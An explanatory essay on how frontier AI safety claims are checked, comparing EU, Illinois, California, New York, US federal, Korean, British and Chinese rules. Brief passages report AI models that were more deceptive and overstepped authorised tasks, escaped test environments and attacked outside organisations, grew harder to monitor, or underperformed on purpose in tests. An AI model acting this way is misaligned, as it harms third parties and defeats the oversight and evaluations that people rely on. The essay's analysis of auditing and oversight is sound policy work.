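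Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

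The decision shows that a developer can hold back a major release because of its own standards, even with competitors close behind, but not that any law required OpenAI to do so. Jain referred to company standards, which may be stricter than the published framework or cover different things. If they aren't part of the framework, OpenAI can lower them without having to publish or justify the change under SB 53. The EU Code would bar a signatory from releasing a model whose risks the signatory had found unacceptable, but a model can miss an internal target without posing such a risk.

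OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. On October 26 it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks later. The next day, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

In its overview of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI doesn't compare it with GPT-6.1 Astra, the version in between, so readers can't tell how far that version fell short or by how much GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded the same standard.

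## Who checks the documents, and what they check

Readers of a system card can't see most of the evidence behind it, so they rely on people with more access to check it. Those people may do any of three different checks. In a *document check*, they confirm that the required papers exist and contain something under each heading. In a *process check*, they confirm that the developer did what its papers describe. In a *reasoning check*, they assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A procedural audit includes the document and process checks but not the reasoning check.

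In the Model Report on the hacking model, which solved 30% of 200 break-in exercises, the developer calls the risk acceptable with a filter on. In a document check, a reviewer confirms that the report contains a justification, a safety margin and a list of conditions for failure. In a process check, a reviewer reads the test logs to confirm that the testers ran all 200 exercises with the safeguards off. Only in a reasoning check would a reviewer object that the 50% threshold is too high because an attacker can try several networks.

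| Arrangement | Document check | Process check | Reasoning check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Nobody outside has to | Nobody outside has to | Nobody outside has to |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Auditor | Auditor, from samples | Only on the choice of controls |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone, for public documents | Attorney general, if evidence reaches him | Only for misleading statements |
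| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Auditor, yearly | Auditor, yearly | Probably not |
| EU Code | AI Office | AI Office, if it chooses | AI Office, if it chooses |
| British defence safety case | Independent safety auditor | Independent safety auditor | Independent safety auditor |

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate in steps. The office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of outside experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer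 can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's page *Article 101*. Developers can be fined for failing to provide information properly as well as for breaking the substantive rules. A company with a turnover of EUR 2 billion could be fined up to EUR 60 million, far more than SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

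*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that evaluators may get the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could learn which tests they ran and train its next model to pass them.

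In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it has preliminary grounds to find a violation.

These powers let the office check the reasoning in a Model Report thoroughly, but they don't oblige it to do so for any particular report. A report with little detail may make such a check more likely, because insufficient information is a ground for evaluating the model directly.

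### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as a first tool of choice and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues aren't enough. The office held such talks for a year before it could enforce anything. The talks are well suited to checking an argument because an official who doubts a safety margin can ask about it and get an answer in the same meeting. But outsiders learn too little about the talks to tell whether anyone has challenged a developer's risk tiers.

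Mätzler reports that the office's first formal requests for information, in August, included extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. These questions mainly serve a process check. The Commission didn't ask every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some.

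Two incidents during the summer led to harder questions. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

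The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

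The question about risk assessments is the closest the office has publicly come to checking a company's reasoning. If a company had argued that its test environment would contain its models, the escape defeated that argument, and the company needs a new one.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies.

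The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both escapes happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats them as a test of how far the rules reach. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. The exemption may matter less for models already on the market. The EU Code treats a serious incident involving a similar model as a reason to update a Model Report, and doesn't limit this to incidents after release.

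The AI Office has few people for this work. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the safety unit had slightly more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

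### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year from January 1, 2028. The law otherwise closely resembles SB 53.

METR sets out the conditions for the audit. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. It can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary, but may require the auditor to read them on site, make no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement.

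The audit report has to contain:

- a finding on whether the developer has substantially complied;
- every material deviation, the reasons for it and recommendations for correcting it;
- an assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the auditor's staff, methods and procedures for avoiding conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who may ask to see more. It must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and skipping the audit counts as a violation.

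METR calls this a procedural compliance audit because the text provides for an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, and never directs the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. The auditor must still confirm that the developer carried out the risk assessments its framework requires, because the transparency report must summarise them.

METR's reading fits the law better than that of the law firm Cooley, which expects auditors to check a company's reasoning too. Cooley writes that AI audits require companies to substantiate judgements about model safety and to demonstrate "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", but it is describing AI audits in general there. Its own list of what the Illinois auditor must evaluate contains only compliance, internal controls, deviations and recommendations. The best evidence for Cooley's reading is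 the requirement of technical expertise, since an auditor could confirm that a committee met without understanding frontier models.

### How a poor framework passes the audit

Alder, the imaginary company with the vague framework, writes a more precise one before its first Illinois audit. Under the new framework, a model counts as dangerous if it solves at least 90% of 200 break-in exercises, and only dangerous models need a filter. A committee reviews the test result and votes before each release. Alder discloses that it uses no outside evaluators.

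| What the auditor looks for | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| A published framework that covers every topic | All topics covered |
| A threshold, and an assessment against it | Threshold of 90%; logs show 60 of 200 exercises solved, or 30% |
| The safeguards that the framework promises | None promised below 90% |
| A review before release | Minutes of the meeting and a vote |
| A transparency report | Published on the day of release |

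The auditor reports that Alder has substantially complied and lists no deviations, but anyone can use a model that breaks into three out of ten networks, with no filter to stop them. Alder has never explained why it chose 90%, and the auditor is not required to ask for an explanation.

Birch's auditor has to report the company's three broken promises (the short outside test, the late retest and the weak filter), and Birch has to publish them. If a court treated each as a separate violation and the last two as repeat violations, the penalties could reach $7 million. A customer who compared the two audit reports would probably choose Alder, even though Birch is the more careful company.

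The audit is still worth having because it prevents Alder from claiming to have run tests that it skipped, and it gives a developer with a good framework a stronger reason to follow it. It would also help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and a watchdog read the same sentence of OpenAI's framework differently. An auditor would have had to decide which reading was right and sign the result.

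### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents, over some weeks | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
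| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, full safety cases, decision records and staff in several departments, over months | The company's tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its own release rules | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | All models and any process or decision, continuously over several years | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
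| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | The company keeps to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

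SecureBio's three-week assessment of several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly at AAL-1. A short test of one product can be accurate and still mislead if people use it to draw conclusions about the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. For example, when Anthropic's biological filters were missing from contractors' chats, a test of the public version of Claude would have shown the filters working. An auditor at AAL-2 might have found the gap by sampling, and continuous monitoring at AAL-3 probably would have exposed it.

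Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and want those conclusions to lapse when the assumptions stop being true. Similarly, a defeater triggers an update under the EU Code.

A higher assurance level gives more certainty about the facts but doesn't necessarily test the argument. An auditor with AAL-3 access to Alder could be almost certain that its model scored 30% and that no secret model scored higher, without ever asking about the 90% threshold. Brundage and colleagues anticipate this danger and want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's. At AAL-2, auditors also verify most or all of a company's safety case. Illinois doesn't require auditors to do either of these things.

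### The Nimrod safety case

Britain has seen what can happen when people approve a safety argument without testing it. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009) that escaping fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct, and that this danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

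The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had led work on a safety case for the Nimrod a few years before the fire. Haddon-Cave considered this the best opportunity to find the flaw. But the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. According to the review, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and didn't make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed the work over. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

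The Nimrod safety case would have passed a document check. It might have passed a superficial process check too, since an independent adviser's approval was on file. Haddon-Cave wanted to retain safety cases, but recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short and having people who know the equipment write them.

### The case against arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. She would have them try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Her objection applies even to conscientious authors.

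In the compressed-air tank example, the engineer who wrote the safety argument set out to prove that the valve opens. An engineer assigned to find a way for the tank to burst would have looked at the damp workshop, the six-year-old valve and the rusting wall. Both engineers could be equally honest and hard-working.

Independent review, which British defence practice and UL 4600 both require, is a good defence of safety cases only if the reviewer has time to read the case and is asked to refute it. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey shows what such a reviewer can add. QinetiQ was also independent, but its approval made the Nimrod safety case look better than it was.

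A second reply is that rules can make authors look for evidence against their own claims, as the UK Ministry of Defence's rule on counter-evidence does. This helps, but the same biased author does the search and may list only objections that are easy to answer. If the search never led the author to lower a figure or add a safeguard, it probably wasn't very serious.

### A challenger for the Model Report

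The developer of the hacking model assumed that real attackers would get past its filter twice as often as its testers did. On that assumption, the filter would block 92% of requests, just above the required 90%. A reviewer who wants to confirm the report will check the arithmetic, while one who wants to refute it will ask why attackers would do only twice as well as the testers. If they did three times as well, the filter would block 88% and the developer's argument would fail.

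The same reviewer could then test whether the model did badly on purpose, a danger the developer left off its list. With access to the parameters, the reviewer could briefly train the model on a few solved exercises. A jump from 30% to 60% on the remaining exercises would suggest that the model had the ability all along, and that the 8 points allowed for under-elicitation were far too few.

The EU Code's shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models can invite an assumption much like the Nimrod team's. A developer whose last model caused no known harm may feel that the next one is safe anyway, especially if it scores about the same. The Code requires a comparison, but a reviewer should ask whether anyone looked for harm from the earlier model or merely heard of none.

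The EU Code doesn't require anyone to try to refute a Model Report, though the AI Office may choose to. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. That would mostly improve the checks on facts, and someone would still have to ask about the 50% line.

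### Who could do it

Besides its own staff, the AI Office can call on the 60 independent experts of the Scientific Panel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. That post was still vacant when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the office's difficulty filling senior jobs.

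Research groups such as METR and SecureBio have the most relevant experience, but they often got it by working with AI developers. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude anyone, but if the Commission applied the requirement strictly, it could lose some of the few people who know how to test these models. Accounting and certification firms have plenty of auditors, but most have never tried to get a model to reveal a hidden ability.

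There are probably too few qualified people to do thorough checks everywhere. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own team. From 2028, Illinois will need a competent auditor for every large developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and creating a body that audits the auditors, as the United States has for accounting firms.

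The staff shortage is more serious for some kinds of check than for others. Suppose the AI Office receives 60 Model Reports a year and its 38 safety staff each work 220 days, which gives 8,360 working days in total. Repeating the tests for all four compulsory risks, with five people spending 20 days on each risk, would take 400 working days per report and 24,000 a year, almost three times the total available. Having two people spend two weeks trying to refute the report's argument would take 20 working days per report and 1,200 a year, about a seventh of the total. The office would have time to challenge the reasoning in every report, and could run its own tests only for reports whose reasoning it finds unsound.

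## The mixed designs lawmakers are adopting

Illinois added its audit to a law that otherwise closely follows California's, and New York had already adopted much of the same text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as part of a wider convergence. It compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI as they stood in June 2026: six US state laws and bills, the EU Code, the commitments leading companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a framework Anthropic had proposed to legislators. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

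CSIS concludes that lawmakers are converging on how to govern a model but not on which models and risks to govern. The claim of convergence is right about the documents developers must produce. It is less convincing about safety arguments, because most of these rules let a developer publish everything required without explaining why its model is safe enough.

### From California to New York and Illinois

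Under the shared pattern, a large developer writes its own framework, publishes a report with each new model, tells the government about serious incidents and risks a fine if it breaks the rules. The law firm DWT's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models everywhere. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also finds all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

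As passed by the legislature in June 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow SB 53 closely. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, omits this ban. It also omits the whistleblower protections and the duty to use third-party evaluators that appeared in earlier versions.

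To enforce the bar, a court would have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, so a sensible developer would have prepared its case before release. CSIS thinks legislators abandon such provisions because companies oppose them and because they seem "overly prescriptive and burdensome". But the bar prescribed no particular test or safeguard. It left the developer to choose its methods and defend the result. Critics of SB 1047 had a better objection to this kind of rule, that nobody could know in advance what "unreasonable" meant.

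A case from April 2026 shows how the bar could have mattered. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model for commercial reasons. The EU Code does bar a signatory from going ahead if the risk is unacceptable, but it leaves that judgement to the signatory.

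New York's additions to the Californian model mostly concern detail and speed. METR notes that New York requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Requiring more detail would improve a framework like that of Alder, the imaginary company that promised only "safeguards suited to the risk". It would do less to improve Alder's later threshold of 90% on the hacking exercises, because a company can describe a threshold in detail without justifying it.

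Illinois also allows 72 hours. (CSIS gives 15 days, but METR, which cites the section of the law, and DWT both give 72 hours.) Apart from the audit, its main addition is a stronger system for internal warnings. Large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously, send them monthly updates, and give directors and officers a quarterly summary. An engineer who thinks a safety margin is too small therefore has a way to tell the board, even though the company never has to justify that margin to the state.

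The Illinois law also contains an almost purely prescriptive rule. From January 2027, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file disclosing who owns the company. A developer without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. However, Illinois can't penalise a developer for releasing a model without ever trying to justify the model's risks.

### Three designs and seven questions

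The state laws and the EU Code use three designs. California and New York make developers disclose the rules they write for themselves. Illinois adds an outside audit, and the EU Code requires developers to justify why the risk is acceptable.

| Question | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who sets the acceptable level of risk, and is it stated? | The developer, if anyone | The developer, if anyone | The developer, in writing and with reasons |
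| 2. Must the document assert that the risk is acceptable? | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Must it give reasons linking the evidence to that assertion? | No | No | Yes |
| 4. Is the evidence fixed by rule or chosen by the developer? | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer, but an auditor sees the records | Chosen by the developer, within minimum standards |
| 5. Must it name the conditions under which the conclusion would fail? | No | No | Yes, if they are foreseeable |
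| 6. Does anyone independent test the reasoning? | No | An auditor tests compliance, but probably not reasoning | The AI Office may |
| 7. Can anyone stop a release if the reasoning fails? | Only the developer | Only the developer | The developer must, and the AI Office can restrict or recall a model |

The audit changes only the fourth and sixth answers. An Illinois developer has to show that it kept its promises, but it doesn't have to give any more reasons than a California developer does. The EU Code differs from the state laws in almost every row.

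The designs look more alike in CSIS's comparison because it uses broader categories. For example, it lists risk thresholds as a common measure and describes them as tiers within which a developer considers the risk acceptable. That description fits the EU Code but not SB 53, whose thresholds don't have to limit the remaining risk.

CSIS also explains that the rules resemble each other because they evolved together, with many of the same people and companies involved. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, after the veto, chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, an author of the California Report, was vice chair of the Code's group on transparency. Because of this overlap, the agreement among the nine documents is weaker evidence for their shared design than it would be if nine groups of experts had arrived at it independently. Part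 of the agreement may simply reflect what the leading companies were willing to accept.

CSIS finds a "lock-in effect" in the United States. After California passed a version of SB 53 that companies could accept, New York's act and a Massachusetts bill quickly became more like it. But Illinois kept its audit requirement. A Michigan bill also includes one, though CSIS thinks legislators may still remove or weaken it.

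### Similar duties, different scope

The rules differ in which models they cover, which affects how many arguments developers have to make. Using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counts three models above the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about 15 more between that and the EU's lower threshold. Both figures may be too low, since Prović counted about 33 models above the EU's threshold in July 2025. The AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, whereas the three state laws rely on fixed thresholds.

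Europe's list of risks is also longer, since it includes large-scale manipulation, which California, New York and Illinois leave out. A developer whose model is unusually good at persuading voters must therefore assess that risk in Europe but can omit it from its Californian framework.

The laws also differ in how severe a harm must be to be covered. New York and Illinois share California's high threshold for a catastrophe, while the EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death and serious harm to property or the environment.

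These differences can matter more than the choice between a checklist and an argument. A demanding duty to justify risks does nothing for people harmed by a model the rules don't cover. But covering more models leaves reviewers less time for each one, and the AI Office has few reviewers.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, but the proposals have become much stricter in six months. The first was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad draft that covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models. Its rules for frontier models followed the state laws and added outside verification. Roll Call's *Bipartisan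 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. This is a form of *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional announcements, the sponsors then spent seven weeks collecting comments, narrowed the preemption and strengthened the auditing rules. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors.

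The July text sorts developers into tiers by both spending and revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the limits, which apply to the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework and yearly compliance audit |
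| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

A company that has spent $2 billion on training but earned only $60 million would be a large developer under the bill, while in California its low revenue would exempt it from most duties. The bill also directs a new official in the Department of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and these could rule out a framework as vague as Alder's first attempt.

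The most important difference from the state laws is in the top tier, where the bill separates compliance auditing from outside verification. The compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, as in Illinois. The outside verifier assesses whether the framework, governance and safeguards are *adequate*, and must report on this at least every six months. If Alder observed its 90% threshold, the auditor would pass it, but the verifier could still object that 90% is far too high.

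The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives the verifier a criterion for acceptable mitigation. Mitigation is acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. None of the three state laws contains such a test. The June draft already listed "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as a defined term, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

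But the criterion may be much too generous. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 10% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The expected yearly loss is 0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion, so the benefits outweigh it five to one. Few people would call a 10% chance of catastrophe acceptable, especially those who would suffer the harm without sharing in the profits. The bill doesn't prescribe a formula, so one verifier could give catastrophes extra weight while another could use this simple calculation.

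The test also doesn't require cheap improvements to a model that already passes. If a $1 million filter would halve the chance of catastrophe in this example, it would save an expected $5 billion a year. The British rule of reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable would clearly require the filter, but the model is acceptable without it under the FRONTIER Act's definition.

The bill also requires an argued assessment, but unusually, the outside verifier has to write it instead of the developer. This could reduce the confirmation bias that worries Leveson, because the verifier has no product to defend. But the verifier knows the model less well and depends on the developer for records. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This may lead some verifiers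 to look harder for problems and others to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

If the verifier finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it can't stop the release itself but must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing by showing that the model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the model is safe. Putting the burden on the government may be fair for an emergency power, but it does little to address serious, uncertain risks that aren't imminent.

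The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been working on a separate plan, according to Stan (2026) in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Their draft would give developers a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, developers could challenge a block in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

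A duty of care requires a safety argument only indirectly. After an accident, or in a dispute over a blocked release, the developer would have to explain why its precautions were reasonable. It could prepare that explanation in advance, but unless the law required it to, the government might not learn the developer's reasons until they were in court.

That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined more than a dozen other groups in a letter asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and to make independent audits compulsory. In October, *Politico* published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the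 market.

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. States could adopt stronger protections. Maloy said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release, with outsiders checking it. A developer could do that with a completed checklist or with a safety case, depending on what the law requires companies to show.

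Two weeks later the outline had become a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call these two the strongest federal proposals so far and count a revised FRONTIER Act as a third serious one. Under all three, a new regulator in the Department of Commerce would set up an evaluation system, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a change from the three-year preemption proposed in June.

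| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | How the government could stop a model | Would it add an argued element? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Emergency order | Yes in the July text, where an outside verifier writes the assessment |
| Senate draft | No text published by mid-September | Block on unsafe models | Indirectly, if the developer has to defend its precautions |
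| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Emergency order | Possibly, depending on what developers must show |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | No release without approval | Probably, depending on the test for approval |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the British arrangement, in which someone other than the author can reject the safety case before the system goes into use. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a regulator can grant licences without assessing an argument for safety. A driving examiner, for example, checks that candidates can perform set manoeuvres and doesn't ask for reasons to think they will drive safely next year. If the regulator approved every model that scored below a fixed limit on fixed tests, the act would create a prescriptive rule, enforced by the regulator's power to block models that failed.

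A federal law could replace much of the compliance work under the state laws even without preempting them. All three states let a developer comply through a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent. Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, according to DWT. Congress would therefore have to require such audits if it wanted one standard to satisfy all three states. The White House's SI Force has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

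### South Korea, Britain and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, partly fits the American pattern. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT instead of publishing a framework. The act sets no acceptable level of risk and doesn't require a safety argument. Its penalties are small. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

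Britain, where safety cases are most established, has been slow to legislate on AI. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised requirements for companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not published a bill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has studied how safety cases for AI could work. But a company that releases a frontier model in Britain has no duty comparable to a British defence contractor's duty to argue that a radar is safe.

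China has gone furthest in the opposite direction, toward prescribed steps. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. The document lists 31 risks, from content that incites subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and prescribes how to test for them.

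| Test | Minimum question bank | Questions drawn at random | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test stops a provider from passing the second with a model that refuses everything. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and continues this approach. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, so a failed test can keep a service off the market.

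The first and fourth questions have unusually clear answers under these rules. The government sets the acceptable level, states it as a number and prescribes much of the evidence. An inspector can check the result without a theory of why the service is safe. Two companies that both score 93% have done something comparable, but the same can't be said of two companies with frameworks under California's law.

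However, the numbers limit how many answers can be bad, not how much harm they can do. A service may give up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, whether they contain mild insults or instructions for a crime. The rule also leaves no margin for chance. If only 89% of a service's answers are acceptable in the long run, it has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% in a sample of 1,000. And the tests cover only a chatbot's replies to questions, so the hacking model from the earlier example could pass all three and still break into 30% of company networks.

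Even this standard relies partly on argument. A provider that replaces a prescribed measure with another must explain the alternative in detail and prove that it is equally effective, much as under the EU Code's "follow or justify" rule. It must also give reasons for treating a requirement as inapplicable. China's approach is still the clearest exception to the claim that regulators are converging, because it sets a fixed test, while the American laws rely on frameworks that developers write themselves and the EU Code relies on justification.

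### Should the law require a full safety case?

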